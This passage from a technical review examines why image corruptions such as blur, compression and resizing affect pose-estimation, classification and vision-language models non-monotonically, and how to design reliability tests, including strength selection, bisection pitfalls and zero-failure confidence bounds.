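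Aliasing also affects noise and edges. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) includes an example in which shrinking an image directly breaks up edges and distorts specks of impulse noise. Smoothing the same image before shrinking it avoids both problems.

#### Shrinking inside the network

Most image networks also shrink their own internal maps several times, which can cause aliasing even if the input is free of it. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, illustrates this with a row of eight values that repeats endlessly:

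0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1.

Max pooling, a common shrinking step, keeps the larger value of each pair, so it reduces the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 to 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves by one pixel, the pairs change and the result is 1, 1, 1, 1, which loses the pattern. If it moves by two pixels, the pattern survives and moves by one place. The larger shift therefore disturbs the network less than the smaller one, so the effect of a shift can be non-monotonic even in a single layer.

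In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), Azulay and Weiss measured how often such small shifts change the answers of six classifiers on 1,000 photographs. Moving the crop diagonally by one pixel changed the top answer of one widely used version of ResNet-50 on 6% of the photographs, and that of another version on 14%. When they shrank the photographs to about 100 pixels and placed them on a black background, a one-pixel shift changed the two versions' answers on 20% and 29% of the photographs. People can't see the difference between the original and shifted images.

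To fix this, Zhang smooths the internal maps before each reduction and retrains the network. In the example above, smoothing with the weights 1, 2, 1 before dropping every second value gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original row and 0.75 throughout for the shifted one, so the two results are much closer. The change raised ResNet-50's accuracy on clean photographs by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points, although smoothing removes information. With the strongest smoothing, the average error on ImageNet-C's damaged images fell from 60.6% to 58.1%.

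Azulay and Weiss found that this remedy works only in part. With small photographs on a black background, a one-pixel shift could still change the smoothed networks' answer about 15% of the time, because networks also apply thresholds, which can undo the benefit of smoothing. In one of their examples, a smoothed and shrunken signal has the values 0, 4, 4, 0, and the same signal shifted by one pixel has the values 1, 6, 1, 0. Both add up to 8, but if the next step sets every value of 5 or less to zero, the first signal becomes all zeros while the 6 remains in the second.

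More recent designs come much closer to a full solution. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes a small transformer, a newer type of network, that avoids aliasing throughout. Its answer stayed the same for 99.2% of images after a random whole-pixel shift, compared with 83.7% for the ordinary version. Accuracy was almost the same (70.5% and 70.4%). With the worst whole-pixel shift for each image, accuracy rose from 50.9% to 69.9%.

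Disturbances other than shifts also tend to have larger effects deeper in a network. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) added noise and fog to a ResNet-18 classifier's input images and found that fewer features stayed stable in later layers than in early ones.

This doesn't prove that blurring a photograph slightly would help a pose model, because Zhang smoothed the maps inside the network and retrained it, whereas a tester blurs the input of a finished model. A tester could check whether aliasing causes an exception in a blur test by repeating the test and smoothing the image properly before shrinking it to the model's input size. If the exception disappears, aliasing at that step probably caused it.

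### Image sizes in training and testing

The classifiers that Azulay and Weiss tested were least stable on images unlike their training data. A one-pixel change altered the answer about 10% of the time when the photograph nearly filled the usual 224-pixel input, and about 30% of the time when the photograph was shrunk to 100 pixels. Changing an image can therefore help a network if it makes the image more like the training data.

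Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, found such an effect in average accuracy. They trained ResNet-50 on images 224 pixels wide and tested it at other sizes without changing the network.

| Width of the test images (pixels) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 64 | 29.4% |
| 128 | 65.4% |
| 224 | 77.0% |
| 256 | 78.0% |
| 288 | 78.4% |
| 320 | 78.3% |
| 384 | 77.7% |
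| 448 | 76.6% |

Accuracy peaked at 288 pixels, not at the training size. If a tester shrank images from 448 pixels, accuracy would rise until 288 and then fall. At 224 pixels, half the original width, it would still be slightly higher than at 448.

The peak comes from how developers prepare training images. To add variety, they crop a random part of each photograph and enlarge it to the full input size, so objects look larger in training than in testing. Touvron and colleagues calculated that an object in a test image has on average about 80% of its size in training. Enlarging the test images by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25, makes up for this. For a network trained at 224 pixels, that means testing at 280 pixels, close to the measured peak.

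Beyond that point, another mismatch outweighs the benefit. ResNet-50 averages its last internal map before classifying the image. This map has 7 by 7 cells for a 224-pixel image and 14 by 14 for a 448-pixel one, and the averages from the larger map fall outside the range the final layer was trained on. When Touvron and colleagues retrained only the last layers at the test size, the peak moved to 384 pixels, where accuracy rose from 77.7% to 79.0%.

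Accuracy also changes less smoothly with image size than the table suggests. When Touvron and colleagues increased the size one pixel at a time, accuracy rose overall but with many small reversals, including a large drop just after 256 pixels. Drops occurred at multiples of 32, where the last internal map gains a row and a column. Some pixels at the edge of the image also go unused when its size doesn't fit the network's step lengths. Touvron and colleagues chose sizes divisible by 32 for their main experiments to avoid these reversals. Testers who compare only such sizes would miss them.

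#### What this could mean for pose models

A top-down pose model is partly protected from differences in image size, because the software scales each person to the same input size. But the scale depends on the box around the person. If the box is 25% too wide and too tall, the person appears at 80% of the intended size. A bottom-up model is more sensitive to these differences, because it has to detect people of every size.

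PoseBench's comparison of input sizes uses models trained for different sizes, so it doesn't test this mechanism. Touvron and colleagues kept the trained network fixed and changed only the test images. To look for a similar peak in pose estimation, a tester would have to run one trained model on the same people at several scales.

The same reasoning may apply to JPEG quality. A network trained mostly on compressed photographs might do slightly better on images of similar quality than on uncompressed ones. Touvron and colleagues varied only image size, so their results can't confirm this. The pose experiment by Wang and colleagues supports it indirectly, because training on other image changes made their model worse on JPEG-compressed images. The effect of compression therefore depends on the training images, but the experiment doesn't show which quality a model handles best.

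### Rounding of keypoint positions

Many pose models don't calculate coordinates directly. For each keypoint they produce a heatmap, a coarse grid of scores in which the highest score marks the most likely position. In HRNet and similar models, one cell of the grid covers 4 by 4 pixels of the network's input. If a person fills a box 400 pixels tall and the input is 256 pixels high, the width of a cell in the original photograph is

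4 × 400 / 256 = 6.25 pixels.

If the software reports the cell with the highest score, a keypoint can move only in steps of 6.25 pixels. If two neighbouring cells score 0.975 and 0.963, a change of about 1% in the scores can reverse their order and move the keypoint by a whole cell.

Most software reduces the problem by moving the result a quarter of a cell towards the neighbour with the higher score. Huang and colleagues show that this rounds every position between two cell centres to either a quarter or three quarters of the way across, so the keypoint moves in half-cell steps of about 3.1 pixels. If keypoints are equally likely to lie anywhere in a cell, the average rounding error along each axis falls from a quarter of a cell to an eighth, or from 1.6 pixels to 0.8.

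Rounding can reverse the result of a blur test. Suppose the true peak of the scores lies between two cells, and weak blur moves it slightly to the right while strong blur moves it a greater distance to the left.

| | Clean | Weak blur | Strong blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of the scores (cells) | 20.45 | 20.55 | 20.15 |
| True shift (image pixels) | – | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Reported position, highest cell only | 20 | 21 | 20 |
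| Measured shift (image pixels) | – | 6.25 | 0 |
| Reported position, quarter-cell correction | 20.25 | 20.75 | 20.25 |
| Measured shift (image pixels) | – | 3.1 | 0 |

Strong blur moves the peak three times as far as weak blur, but after rounding, only weak blur appears to move the keypoint. This happens only because the two blurs shift the peak in opposite directions. If the peak moved steadily to the right as the blur grew, the rounded position could stay the same or jump to the right, but it could never move back.

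Rounding matters mainly at strict thresholds. If the person's shoulders are 90 pixels apart, a jump of 6.25 pixels is about 0.07 shoulder widths, which violates a metamorphic rule with a threshold of 0.05 but not one with a threshold of 0.2. Rounding can change a measured shift by at most one cell along each axis, so it can't explain why a model stops detecting a person altogether.

Choosing the highest score can also cause much larger jumps. If a heatmap has one peak on the left wrist and an almost equal one on the right wrist, a tiny change in the scores can move the keypoint from one arm to the other. A finer grid would not prevent this, because the jump doesn't come from rounding.

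#### Finding positions between the cells

DARK and UDP, two methods from 2019, recover positions between the cells. DARK, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distribution-Aware Coordinate Representation for Human Pose Estimation*, relies on the shape of the peak. Developers train heatmap models to produce a bell curve around each keypoint, and the logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola. The slope and curvature at the highest cell are enough to find the top of the parabola. In one dimension, with m as the highest cell, the formula is

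position = m − slope / curvature.

If cells 19, 20 and 21 have scores of 0.769, 0.975 and 0.963, their logarithms are about −0.263, −0.025 and −0.038. The slope at cell 20 is half the difference between the outer two logarithms, or 0.1125. The curvature is the sum of the outer two minus twice the middle one, or −0.25. The estimated position is therefore 20 + 0.1125/0.25 = 20.45, which matches the peak in the invented example. If weak blur moves the peak to 20.55, DARK's estimate shifts by a tenth of a cell instead of a whole one.

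Real heatmaps often have several small peaks near the highest cell, so DARK first smooths the heatmap. It also corrects the training data by centring each bell curve on the exact position of the labelled keypoint. Developers used to round that position to a whole cell, which taught the network slightly wrong positions.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of these steps on COCO, using HRNet-W32 with a small input of 128 by 96 pixels. Average precision was 61.2 with the highest cell alone, 66.9 with the quarter-cell correction and 68.4 with DARK's formula. Correcting the training data as well raised it to 70.7. The network design was the same throughout, so the 9.5-point difference came from how the software converted between coordinates and heatmaps.

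The benefit shrinks as the input grows, as expected if rounding is the cause. The cell widths in this table are for a box 400 pixels tall.

| Input size | Cell width (image pixels) | Quarter-cell correction | DARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 96 | 12.5 | 66.9 | 70.7 |
| 256 × 192 | 6.25 | 74.4 | 75.6 |
| 384 × 288 | 4.2 | 75.8 | 76.6 |

Strict scoring also makes the benefit clearer. On MPII, another collection of labelled photographs, DARK raised the share of keypoints within half a head length of the label from 90.3% to just 90.6%, but it raised the share within a tenth of a head length from 37.7% to 42.0%.

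*Train Your Data Processor* (2020) criticises DARK for using only part of the heatmap and instead computes a weighted average over all of it. This average doesn't depend on which cell has the highest score, but if the heatmap has a peak on each wrist, the average could fall between the wrists.

In one version of Unbiased Data Processing (UDP), a method by Huang and colleagues, the network marks the cells near a keypoint and predicts the offset from each cell to the keypoint. The software takes the cell with the highest score and adds its predicted offset. If the keypoint is at 20.45, cell 20 should give 20 + 0.45 and cell 21 should give 21 − 0.55. If the highest score moves from one cell to the other, the result stays the same, provided the predicted offsets are accurate.

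UDP also corrects an error in how pose software combines a model's results for an image and its mirror image. Many systems average the two to improve accuracy. A row of 256 pixels has 255 steps between the centres of its first and last pixels, but many programs used 256 when they converted positions between the input and the heatmap. With 4 input pixels per cell, the two results then differ by three quarters of a cell even if the network is perfect, and their average is off by 0.375 cells, or 2.3 pixels in the example. Several developers had shifted the mirrored result by one cell to compensate, which reduced the error to 0.125 cells but did not remove its cause.

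Ma and colleagues tested whether the two methods also raise relative robustness, the share of a model's score on clean images that it keeps on altered ones.

| Model | Method | Clean | Altered | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet-W32 | Neither | 74.90 | 56.33 | 75.20% |
| HRNet-W32 | DARK | 75.72 | 57.00 | 75.28% |
| HRNet-W32 | UDP | 76.11 | 57.22 | 75.18% |
| HRNet-W48 | Neither | 75.58 | 57.52 | 76.10% |
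| HRNet-W48 | DARK | 76.38 | 58.01 | 75.95% |
| HRNet-W48 | UDP | 76.76 | 58.23 | 75.87% |

Both methods raised the scores on clean and altered images by about the same proportion, so relative robustness hardly changed. HRNet-W32 still lost 18 to 19 points on altered images with either method, so rounding can explain very little of that loss. Stability could still have changed, because DARK or UDP might prevent many small keypoint jumps between a clean image and its blurred copy. Preventing those jumps would barely change the average scores or their ratio if the keypoints were close enough to the labels both before and after the jump.

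## Vision-language and driving models: when strength and effect part ways

Vision-language models answer questions about images, and in some recent tests a weak image change harmed their performance more than a strong one. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) altered the images in two sets of multiple-choice questions, using 42 transformations at three strengths each and seven more that have no strength setting. It tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

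The clearest reversal came from glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels so that the picture looks like it is behind frosted glass. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy two model families lost at weak, medium and strong settings on 869 questions from MMBench, a general test of image understanding.

| Transformation | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 7.0 / 5.6 / 4.1 | 9.8 / 8.3 / 7.1 |
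| Zoom blur | 0.6 / 4.7 / 10.9 | 1.6 / 7.2 / 13.4 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 / 0.4 / 6.1 | 0.6 / 1.6 / 13.0 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.6 |

Gemma 3, from a third family, also lost less as glass blur grew stronger (10.7 points at the weak setting and 5.5 at the strong one). Saxena and colleagues suspect that scrambled pixels disrupt these models because their vision networks divide an image into small patches. That could explain why glass blur lowers scores, but not why the weak setting lowers them more. The usual program for glass blur smooths the image as well as scrambling its pixels. If theirs does too, the heavier smoothing at the strong setting may hide some of the scrambling, and neither setting's images would then be clearly harder than the other's.

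Saxena and colleagues report many other reversals, but their counting method probably overstates the number. They count a violation whenever the loss shrinks at all from one strength to the next. The losses at three strengths can fall in six orders, only one of which rises throughout, so a transformation with no real effect would produce a violation about five times in six by chance. Many transformations had almost no effect at the weak setting, where 304 of 378 combinations of model and transformation lowered the MMBench score by at most one point, or fewer than nine questions. Large losses did become more common with strength, as only two combinations lost more than 10 points at the weak setting, compared with 38 at the strong one.

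### Questions answered rightly or wrongly on the clean image

A change in average accuracy combines right answers that become wrong with wrong answers that become right. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*. They tested 13 models on 849 multiple-choice questions, applying each of 19 transformations to every image at five strengths. From a pool of 4,000 questions, they had kept only those on which three small models' answers varied with the strength of the transformation. The set therefore exaggerates how often an image change alters an answer.

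The next table gives the results as percentages of all pairs of clean and altered images.

| | Right on the altered image | Wrong on the altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the clean image | 39.9 | 12.0 |
| Wrong on the clean image | 4.8 | 43.2 |

The models lost 23% of their right answers and corrected 10% of their wrong ones, so accuracy fell from 52.0% to 44.7%.

Sui and colleagues also measured the gap between a model's confidence and the correctness of its answer. At 80% confidence, the gap is 0.2 for a right answer and 0.8 for a wrong one. Their reliability score rises when an image change narrows this gap and falls when the change widens it. They deduct extra if the model grows more certain while the gap widens, or less certain while it narrows. Averaged over all strengths, the score was about −0.18 for questions a model had answered correctly on the clean image and +0.03 for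 those it had answered incorrectly.

As the image changes grew stronger, the first figure became more negative and the second more positive. Sui and colleagues interpret the gains as instability rather than robustness, because strong changes alter the answers and some wrong ones become correct by chance.

A simpler explanation accounts for most of this. A wrong answer can't become less correct, so any change in its correctness is an improvement. Its reliability score can still fall if the model becomes more confident in its mistake. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and an image change makes it guess at random on some share of them.

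| Share of questions guessed | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 | 2 | 53 |
| 60% | 27 | 6 | 39 |

The number of corrections triples, although the model only guesses more often.

The published figures allow a rough test of this explanation. On average, the models changed their answer on 24% of the altered images. Answers went from right to wrong on 12.0% of the images and from wrong to right on 4.8%, so on about 7% they went from one wrong answer to another. The models therefore changed about 24% of their wrong answers and 23% of their right ones. About 41% of the changed wrong answers became right, compared with the 33% expected if the models had switched at random to one of the three other options.

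Chance could therefore explain most of the corrections. The rest may have occurred because the right option was often the model's second choice, or because some questions had fewer than four options. Both explanations fit Sui and colleagues' view that the gains are not a sign of robustness.

They also followed each model's answer to each question through all five strengths of each transformation, which gave 209,703 series. They call a series a "transient loss" if the model is right on the clean image, fails at some strength and recovers at a greater one. All 13 models had such series, so none had nested failure sets. It is unknown how common these series would be on ordinary questions, because the researchers selected questions whose answers were likely to change.

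### Degraded images that seem to help

Some multimodal models have scored higher on degraded images than on clean ones. In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) added noise, two kinds of blur, snow or fog to the images in several question sets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about figures and photographs.

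| Model | Clean | Noise | Motion blur | Out-of-focus blur | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 23.3 | 24.2 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 24.1 | 24.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 26.5 | 29.8 | 25.2 | 25.7 | 28.7 | 30.7 |
| Phi-3-Vision | 45.2 | 42.0 | 32.5 | 32.6 | 42.2 | 45.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-3B | 61.6 | 57.5 | 56.6 | 56.5 | 52.9 | 61.6 |

Only the two weakest models gained on average. The fog results may be unreliable, because Phi-3-Vision and its successor, Phi-3.5-Vision, each have identical scores for clean and foggy images in all 12 subcategories of MathVista, which suggests an error in the test or the table. On TextVQA, where models have to read text in the image, every model did worse with every change. Motion blur cut Qwen's score from 77.9 to 61.4.

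LLaVA-1.5 gained an average of 1.08 points on MathVista, or about 11 answers if the researchers used the usual set of 1,000 questions. Its score rose under all five changes, but these gains are not independent evidence because each is measured against the same clean score. A slightly unlucky result on the clean images would have produced all five.

Xing and colleagues suggest that degrading an image can help a model concentrate on the parts that matter for the question. They measured how widely LLaVA-1.5 spread its attention (the weight it gave to different image regions) on a set of science questions, and found that its attention generally became more concentrated as images got worse. But its accuracy on the questions with images averaged 64.6% across the five image changes, slightly below the 64.9% on clean images. Snow and fog each lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. More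 concentrated attention therefore did not reliably lead to better answers.

Saxena and colleagues found even smaller gains. Brightness changes and weak noise raised average accuracy on MMBench by 0.1 to 0.2 points, or one or two questions out of 869, which they note may be chance. Degrading an image does correct some individual answers, as it did for 4.8% of pairs in Sui and colleagues' test, but the evidence that it raises a model's average score is much weaker. The accuracy peak that Touvron and colleagues found when they enlarged test images is better supported, because they traced it to how the network was trained.

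### An image-health score for driving cameras

A program's estimate of how badly an image has deteriorated may not track the strength of the change either. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) applies 12 transformations at five strengths to ten short clips from a camera behind a car's windscreen, producing 600 altered clips. Each clip has a health score from 0 to 1, which a baseline network estimates from the frames. The network makes no driving decisions, so its results don't show whether the changes would make a car brake or steer worse.

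Aher calculates the "true" health score from the strength setting and a weight for the type of change, so it doesn't measure harm to driving either, and it always falls as strength rises. Only the network's predictions could have broken this pattern. The average prediction fell steadily with strength for six of the 12 types of change. The table gives some of these averages, with the correlation between the predicted and calculated scores.

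| Change | Correlation | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underexposure | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Motion blur | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Low light | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Fog | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Sensor noise | −0.16 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Clean clips scored 0.38 on average. JPEG compression barely changed the network's scores, and it rated noisy clips as healthier than clean ones. Foggy clips scored close to zero even at the weakest level, and their scores fell steadily as the fog thickened. The network also scored dark clips as if they were damaged. Two clean night clips got only 0.15 and 0.18, lower than many altered clips.

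Each average in the table covers just ten clips. Aher also reports a "monotonicity fraction" of 0.475 without defining it. Ten clips and 12 types of change give 120 series, and 57/120 is exactly 0.475, so the fraction may mean that predictions fell steadily in 57 of them.

### Calibrating strength by image similarity

Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, set some of their strength levels by measuring how much each change altered the image, rather than taking them all from an existing list. They studied classifiers that first score an image for a list of concepts, such as features of a bird, and then use those scores to name what the image shows. They took four of their ten transformations directly from ImageNet-C, with its five levels. The other six imitate camera faults such as dead pixels, lost rows and covered patches.

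For these six, they compared clean and altered versions of 500 images before running any classifier. One measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / average squared difference between pixels).

A higher PSNR means the images are more alike. The other measure, SSIM, compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. Zhang and colleagues required similarity to fall with each level, from a PSNR of about 25 at level 1 to between 12 and 14 at level 5. Setting the levels in advance kept them from choosing strengths that made a particular model look good or bad.

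This put the levels of each transformation in a sensible order. The classifier DCBM was 70% accurate on clean images, and its average accuracy on ImageNet fell at every level for all ten types. But the same level was harder for some types than for others.

| Change | Level | PSNR | SSIM | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered patches | 1 | 24.6 | 0.97 | 65% |
| Gaussian noise | 1 | 24.5 | 0.58 | 54% |
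| JPEG compression | 5 | 24.7 | 0.71 | 24% |
| Covered patches | 5 | 11.8 | 0.67 | 47% |
| Black and white specks | 5 | 11.4 | 0.14 | 18% |
| Gaussian noise | 5 | 13.4 | 0.17 | 5% |

The first three rows have nearly the same PSNR, but accuracy ranges from 24% to 65%. SSIM doesn't match the order of accuracy either, because it is higher for the JPEG images than for the noisy ones. At level 5, the typical pixel error was about 15 brightness levels for JPEG and 66 for covered patches, but JPEG did much more harm. Covering a patch destroys everything beneath it but leaves the rest of the picture intact, while compression affects fine detail everywhere.

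Zhang and colleagues warn that equal levels don't mean equal difficulty, and add that their own six changes are often harsher at level 5 than the four from ImageNet-C. That is true when measured by pixel difference, but the six new changes were less harmful to DCBM. Its average accuracy at level 5 was 33% under them and 18% under the four older ones.

Image-quality scores that don't require a clean original also predict model performance poorly. Drenkow and Unberath (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness*, tested whether four such scores could predict which ImageNet-C images three classifiers would get right. Predictions based on these scores ranked a correctly classified image above a misclassified one 48% to 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. However, the test compared different photographs and different types of damage,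 so the scores might do better at ordering several strengths of one change to a single photograph.

### What carries over to pose models

Sui and colleagues' way of splitting results applies directly to pose estimation, but it needs labels to separate corrections from new mistakes, because a metamorphic test counts both as violations.

The share of lucky corrections on multiple-choice questions will not carry over to pose estimation. A random guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. If a person's shoulders are 100 pixels apart and the threshold is 0.2 shoulder widths, a wrist placed at random in a 1,280 by 720 pixel frame has about a 0.14% chance of counting as correct. So when a pose model recovers under stronger blur, guessing is an unlikely cause, and a shifted crop or a crossed threshold is more plausible. Left-right confusion is an exception, because there are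 only two candidates and a random switch often corrects the mistake.

Similarity measures are even less suitable for pose than for classification, because one small area can decide the result. Suppose a tester hides a hand in the same frame behind a 40-by-40-pixel patch, changing each covered pixel by 100 brightness levels. The PSNR is about 36, so by that measure the change is milder than any in Zhang and colleagues' study, even though the hand is no longer visible. Measuring similarity only around the hand would help, but it still couldn't show which details a particular model relies on.

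In the concept classifiers, as in pose systems built in stages, a later step can also magnify a small error from an earlier one. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, dead pixels lowered a concept's score for a photograph of a cockatoo from 0.00066 to 0.00058. DCBM divides each score by its usual spread, here only 0.00003, so the value passed to the final step fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the classifier labelled the bird an egret instead. MediaPipe Holistic's rule for the hand region similarly magnifies small errors.

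## Designing reliability tests when strength does not predict failure

A pose system sometimes fails on an image under weak blur but succeeds on the same image under strong blur, so testing only at the strongest setting can't show that the system is reliable. A better test covers many strengths across the range expected in the intended use and records the result for every image. Even then, a perfect score is evidence only about the tested settings and images similar to those in the test. Mathematical proofs can cover a continuous range of image changes, but so far only for fairly simple systems, and often for changes that differ from those a camera produces.

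### Choosing strengths from the intended use

The length of a motion blur depends on how fast the body part moves, how long the exposure lasts and how large the person appears:

blur length in pixels = speed × exposure time × pixels per metre.

Suppose a fitness app has to track wrists that move at up to 3 metres per second, and the phone's exposure lasts a hundredth of a second. A wrist can move 3 centimetres in that time. If a person 1.7 metres tall is 850 pixels tall in the image, one metre covers 500 pixels and the blur is up to 15 pixels long. If the same person stands further away and is only 340 pixels tall, the blur is up to 6 pixels long. In a dim room, an exposure of a thirtieth of a second would lengthen the 15-pixel blur to 50 pixels. A test with blur lengths from 5 to 11 pixels would leave out much of what this app has to handle.

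Weak settings also matter because most frames in ordinary use have little blur. The next table combines the failure rates on film frames under horizontal blur with how often each blur length occurs. The failure rates are estimated from Duran and colleagues' results, and the frequencies are invented.

| Blur length | Frames that fail | Share of frames in use (invented) | Failures per 1,000 frames in use |
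|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.7% | 60% | 52 |
| 7 | 12.0% | 25% | 30 |
| 9 | 18.1% | 10% | 18 |
| 11 | 22.9% | 5% | 11 |

The shortest blur is the least harmful per frame, but it causes almost half of the failures. A tester who reported only the result for length 11 would overstate the overall failure rate of about 11% and omit the setting that causes the most failures.

To test motion blur, the tester runs every length in every direction and compares lengths only within the same direction, because changing either can alter the result. Saving the kernels also helps, because the pixel grid can make a blur's true length and direction differ from the settings.

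#### The limit of what people can see

The intended use may include blur so strong that nobody could find the wrist. De Silva and colleagues point out that if a change destroys the content of an image, the tester can't blame the model for failing, while a change that is too weak makes the test trivial. For a pose model, a natural upper limit is the strength at which people can no longer place the keypoint reliably.

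A tester can measure this limit by showing blurred images to several people who have not seen the clean versions. Each person marks the wrist, and the tester calculates how far apart the marks are. If the model has to be accurate to 0.2 shoulder widths and the marks are usually within 0.1 of each other, the tester can fairly expect the model to find the wrist too. If the marks are 0.4 apart, the tester learns little about the model from a violation. With 100 images, five blur lengths and five people, the test requires 2,500 marks, or about seven hours of marking at ten seconds each.

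The amount of blur that hides a keypoint varies between keypoints and between images. A blur that hides a wrist in front of a patterned shirt may leave it visible against a white wall. People's accuracy may not fall steadily as the blur gets longer, because a longer blur can bring back a pattern that a shorter one erased. The tester therefore needs people to mark the keypoints at every blur length tested, and can't assume that a keypoint visible at one length is visible at all shorter ones.

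This kind of requirement makes a test fair, but it doesn't make the system safe. If the wrist is invisible in 5% of an app's frames, the app still has to handle those frames. The tester could require the model to return no wrist position for them instead of a wrong one. People also guess the positions of hidden joints from the rest of the body, so they may agree on a wrong answer.

### How bisection can miss a failure

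Bisection seems an easy way to avoid most of the runs needed to test many strengths. The tester starts with a weak setting that passes and a strong one that fails, tries the middle, and keeps the half of the range where the result changes. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses this method to find how much haze, blur or contrast change an image classifier can withstand. On its scale from 0 to 1, nine halvings narrow the limit to within 0.002, while testing every step of that size would take 500 runs.

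Suppose a pose model fails on an image at blur lengths 5 and 11 and passes at 1, 3, 7 and 9. The midpoint of 1 to 11 is 6, which a tester using only odd lengths rounds up to 7.

| Length tested | Result | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 11 | Pass and fail | 1 to 11 |
| 7 | Pass | 7 to 11 |
| 9 | Pass | 9 to 11 |

The tester reports that the model is safe up to length 9 but never tried length 5, where the model fails. If the tester had rounded 6 down to 5, the search would have tried 3 next and ended with a safe limit of 3. The model and image are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the rounding.

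Bisection always finds two neighbouring settings where a pass turns into a failure. It finds the limit of safe operation only if the image fails at every strength above the first failure. Paterson and colleagues likewise warn that, in their own tests, a pass at one strength does not guarantee a pass at weaker ones.

They also compared bisection with a formal proof method on 30 traffic signs, using two small networks, and the two methods gave the same limits every time. But the comparison covered only haze, which they compute by mixing the image with a single colour. This lowers all contrast in the same proportion, so adding haze can't restore a pattern as lengthening a blur can. With only 30 signs, bisection could also be wrong for up to about 10% of similar images without any disagreement appearing.

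In the blur example, bisection takes four runs and a complete test takes six, so bisection saves few runs. On a finer scale, a tester can run evenly spaced strengths first and then bisect between neighbours with different results. This locates the edges of every failure the first runs hit, though it can miss a failure between two neighbours that both pass.

### What to record for each image

The failure rate at each strength doesn't show which images fail, so the tester should store the result for every image at every setting. Recording the size of the error is more useful than recording only a pass or fail, because it separates errors close to the threshold from frames where the whole person disappears from the model's output and then reappears.

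Missed detections need their own count. For each clean image and its changed copy, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Person found in the changed image | Nobody found in the changed image |
|---|---|---|
| Person found in the clean image | Measure how far the keypoints moved | Lost detection |
| Nobody found in the clean image | New detection | Missed both times, if the image shows a person |

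A single error score hides these differences. For example, Duran and colleagues' score treats lost and new detections alike, although a new detection usually means the change helped. Reporting all four counts alongside the keypoint error separates these outcomes and shows when the average error fell only because the hardest cases were no longer detected.

In a system with several stages, the tester should also save each stage's output: the person's bounding box, the confidence scores, the crop positions and the final keypoints. This adds only a few numbers per image. If a hand is missing at blur length 5 and present at length 9, the tester can use these values to check whether the hand model's confidence crossed its threshold or the crop cut off the fingers. Rerunning the failed images with the crop region from the clean image then helps to identify which stage caused the failure.

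#### Checking a sample against labels

When two outputs disagree, only a label can show which is wrong. The same labels can be used for the clean image and every copy with a centred blur. Geo and colleagues measured a correction time of 14 seconds per person for body keypoints. At that rate, labelling 100 single-person frames takes about 23 minutes.

In some violations, both outputs are acceptable. If the model places a wrist 0.15 shoulder widths too far left in the clean image and 0.15 too far right in the blurred one, both errors are below a threshold of 0.2, but the outputs are 0.3 apart.

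A random sample of 100 violations gives a rough idea of how many are real. If the blurred output is wrong in 60 of them, the true share among all violations is probably between 50% and 70%. Testers should also sample frames that passed, to catch mistakes that the model makes on both images.

### What a test without failures proves

If a system fails on a share p of all images, the chance that it passes on n independent images in a row is

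(1 − p)ⁿ.

Duran and colleagues' test used 835 film frames. If a model fails on about 0.36% of images, a test of that size has a 5% chance of finding no failures. A tester who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.36%. For any large test of n images without failures, this upper limit is approximately 3/n.

A failure rate of 0.36% may still be too high, since it would mean a failure about every nine seconds in a video with 30 frames per second. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 images without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. A single failure among the 835 images raises the upper limit to 0.57%. MediaPipe Holistic is far from these rates, since even the shortest horizontal blur made it fail on almost 9% of the film frames.

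The calculation assumes that the images are independent, but neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. Treating the 55,775 frames of signed weather forecasts as independent would give a limit of 0.005%. If the frames came from 500 clips, and each clip passed or failed as a whole, the limit would be 0.6%. The images must also be a random sample of those the system will process, so a perfect score on film frames is weak evidence about patients walking through a clinic.

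The limit applies only to the settings tested, so finding no failures at length 11 would not show that failures are rare at length 5. To cover several settings at once, the tester can count an image as a failure if the model fails on it at any of, say, 20 settings. If none of the 835 images fails, the share of images that fail at one or more of these settings is below 0.36%, and so is the failure rate at each setting. This still does not cover lengths between those tested.

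Without labels, the figure is an upper limit on how often predictions for the clean and changed images differ, but the rate of wrong keypoints could be much higher.

### Proofs over a range of blur

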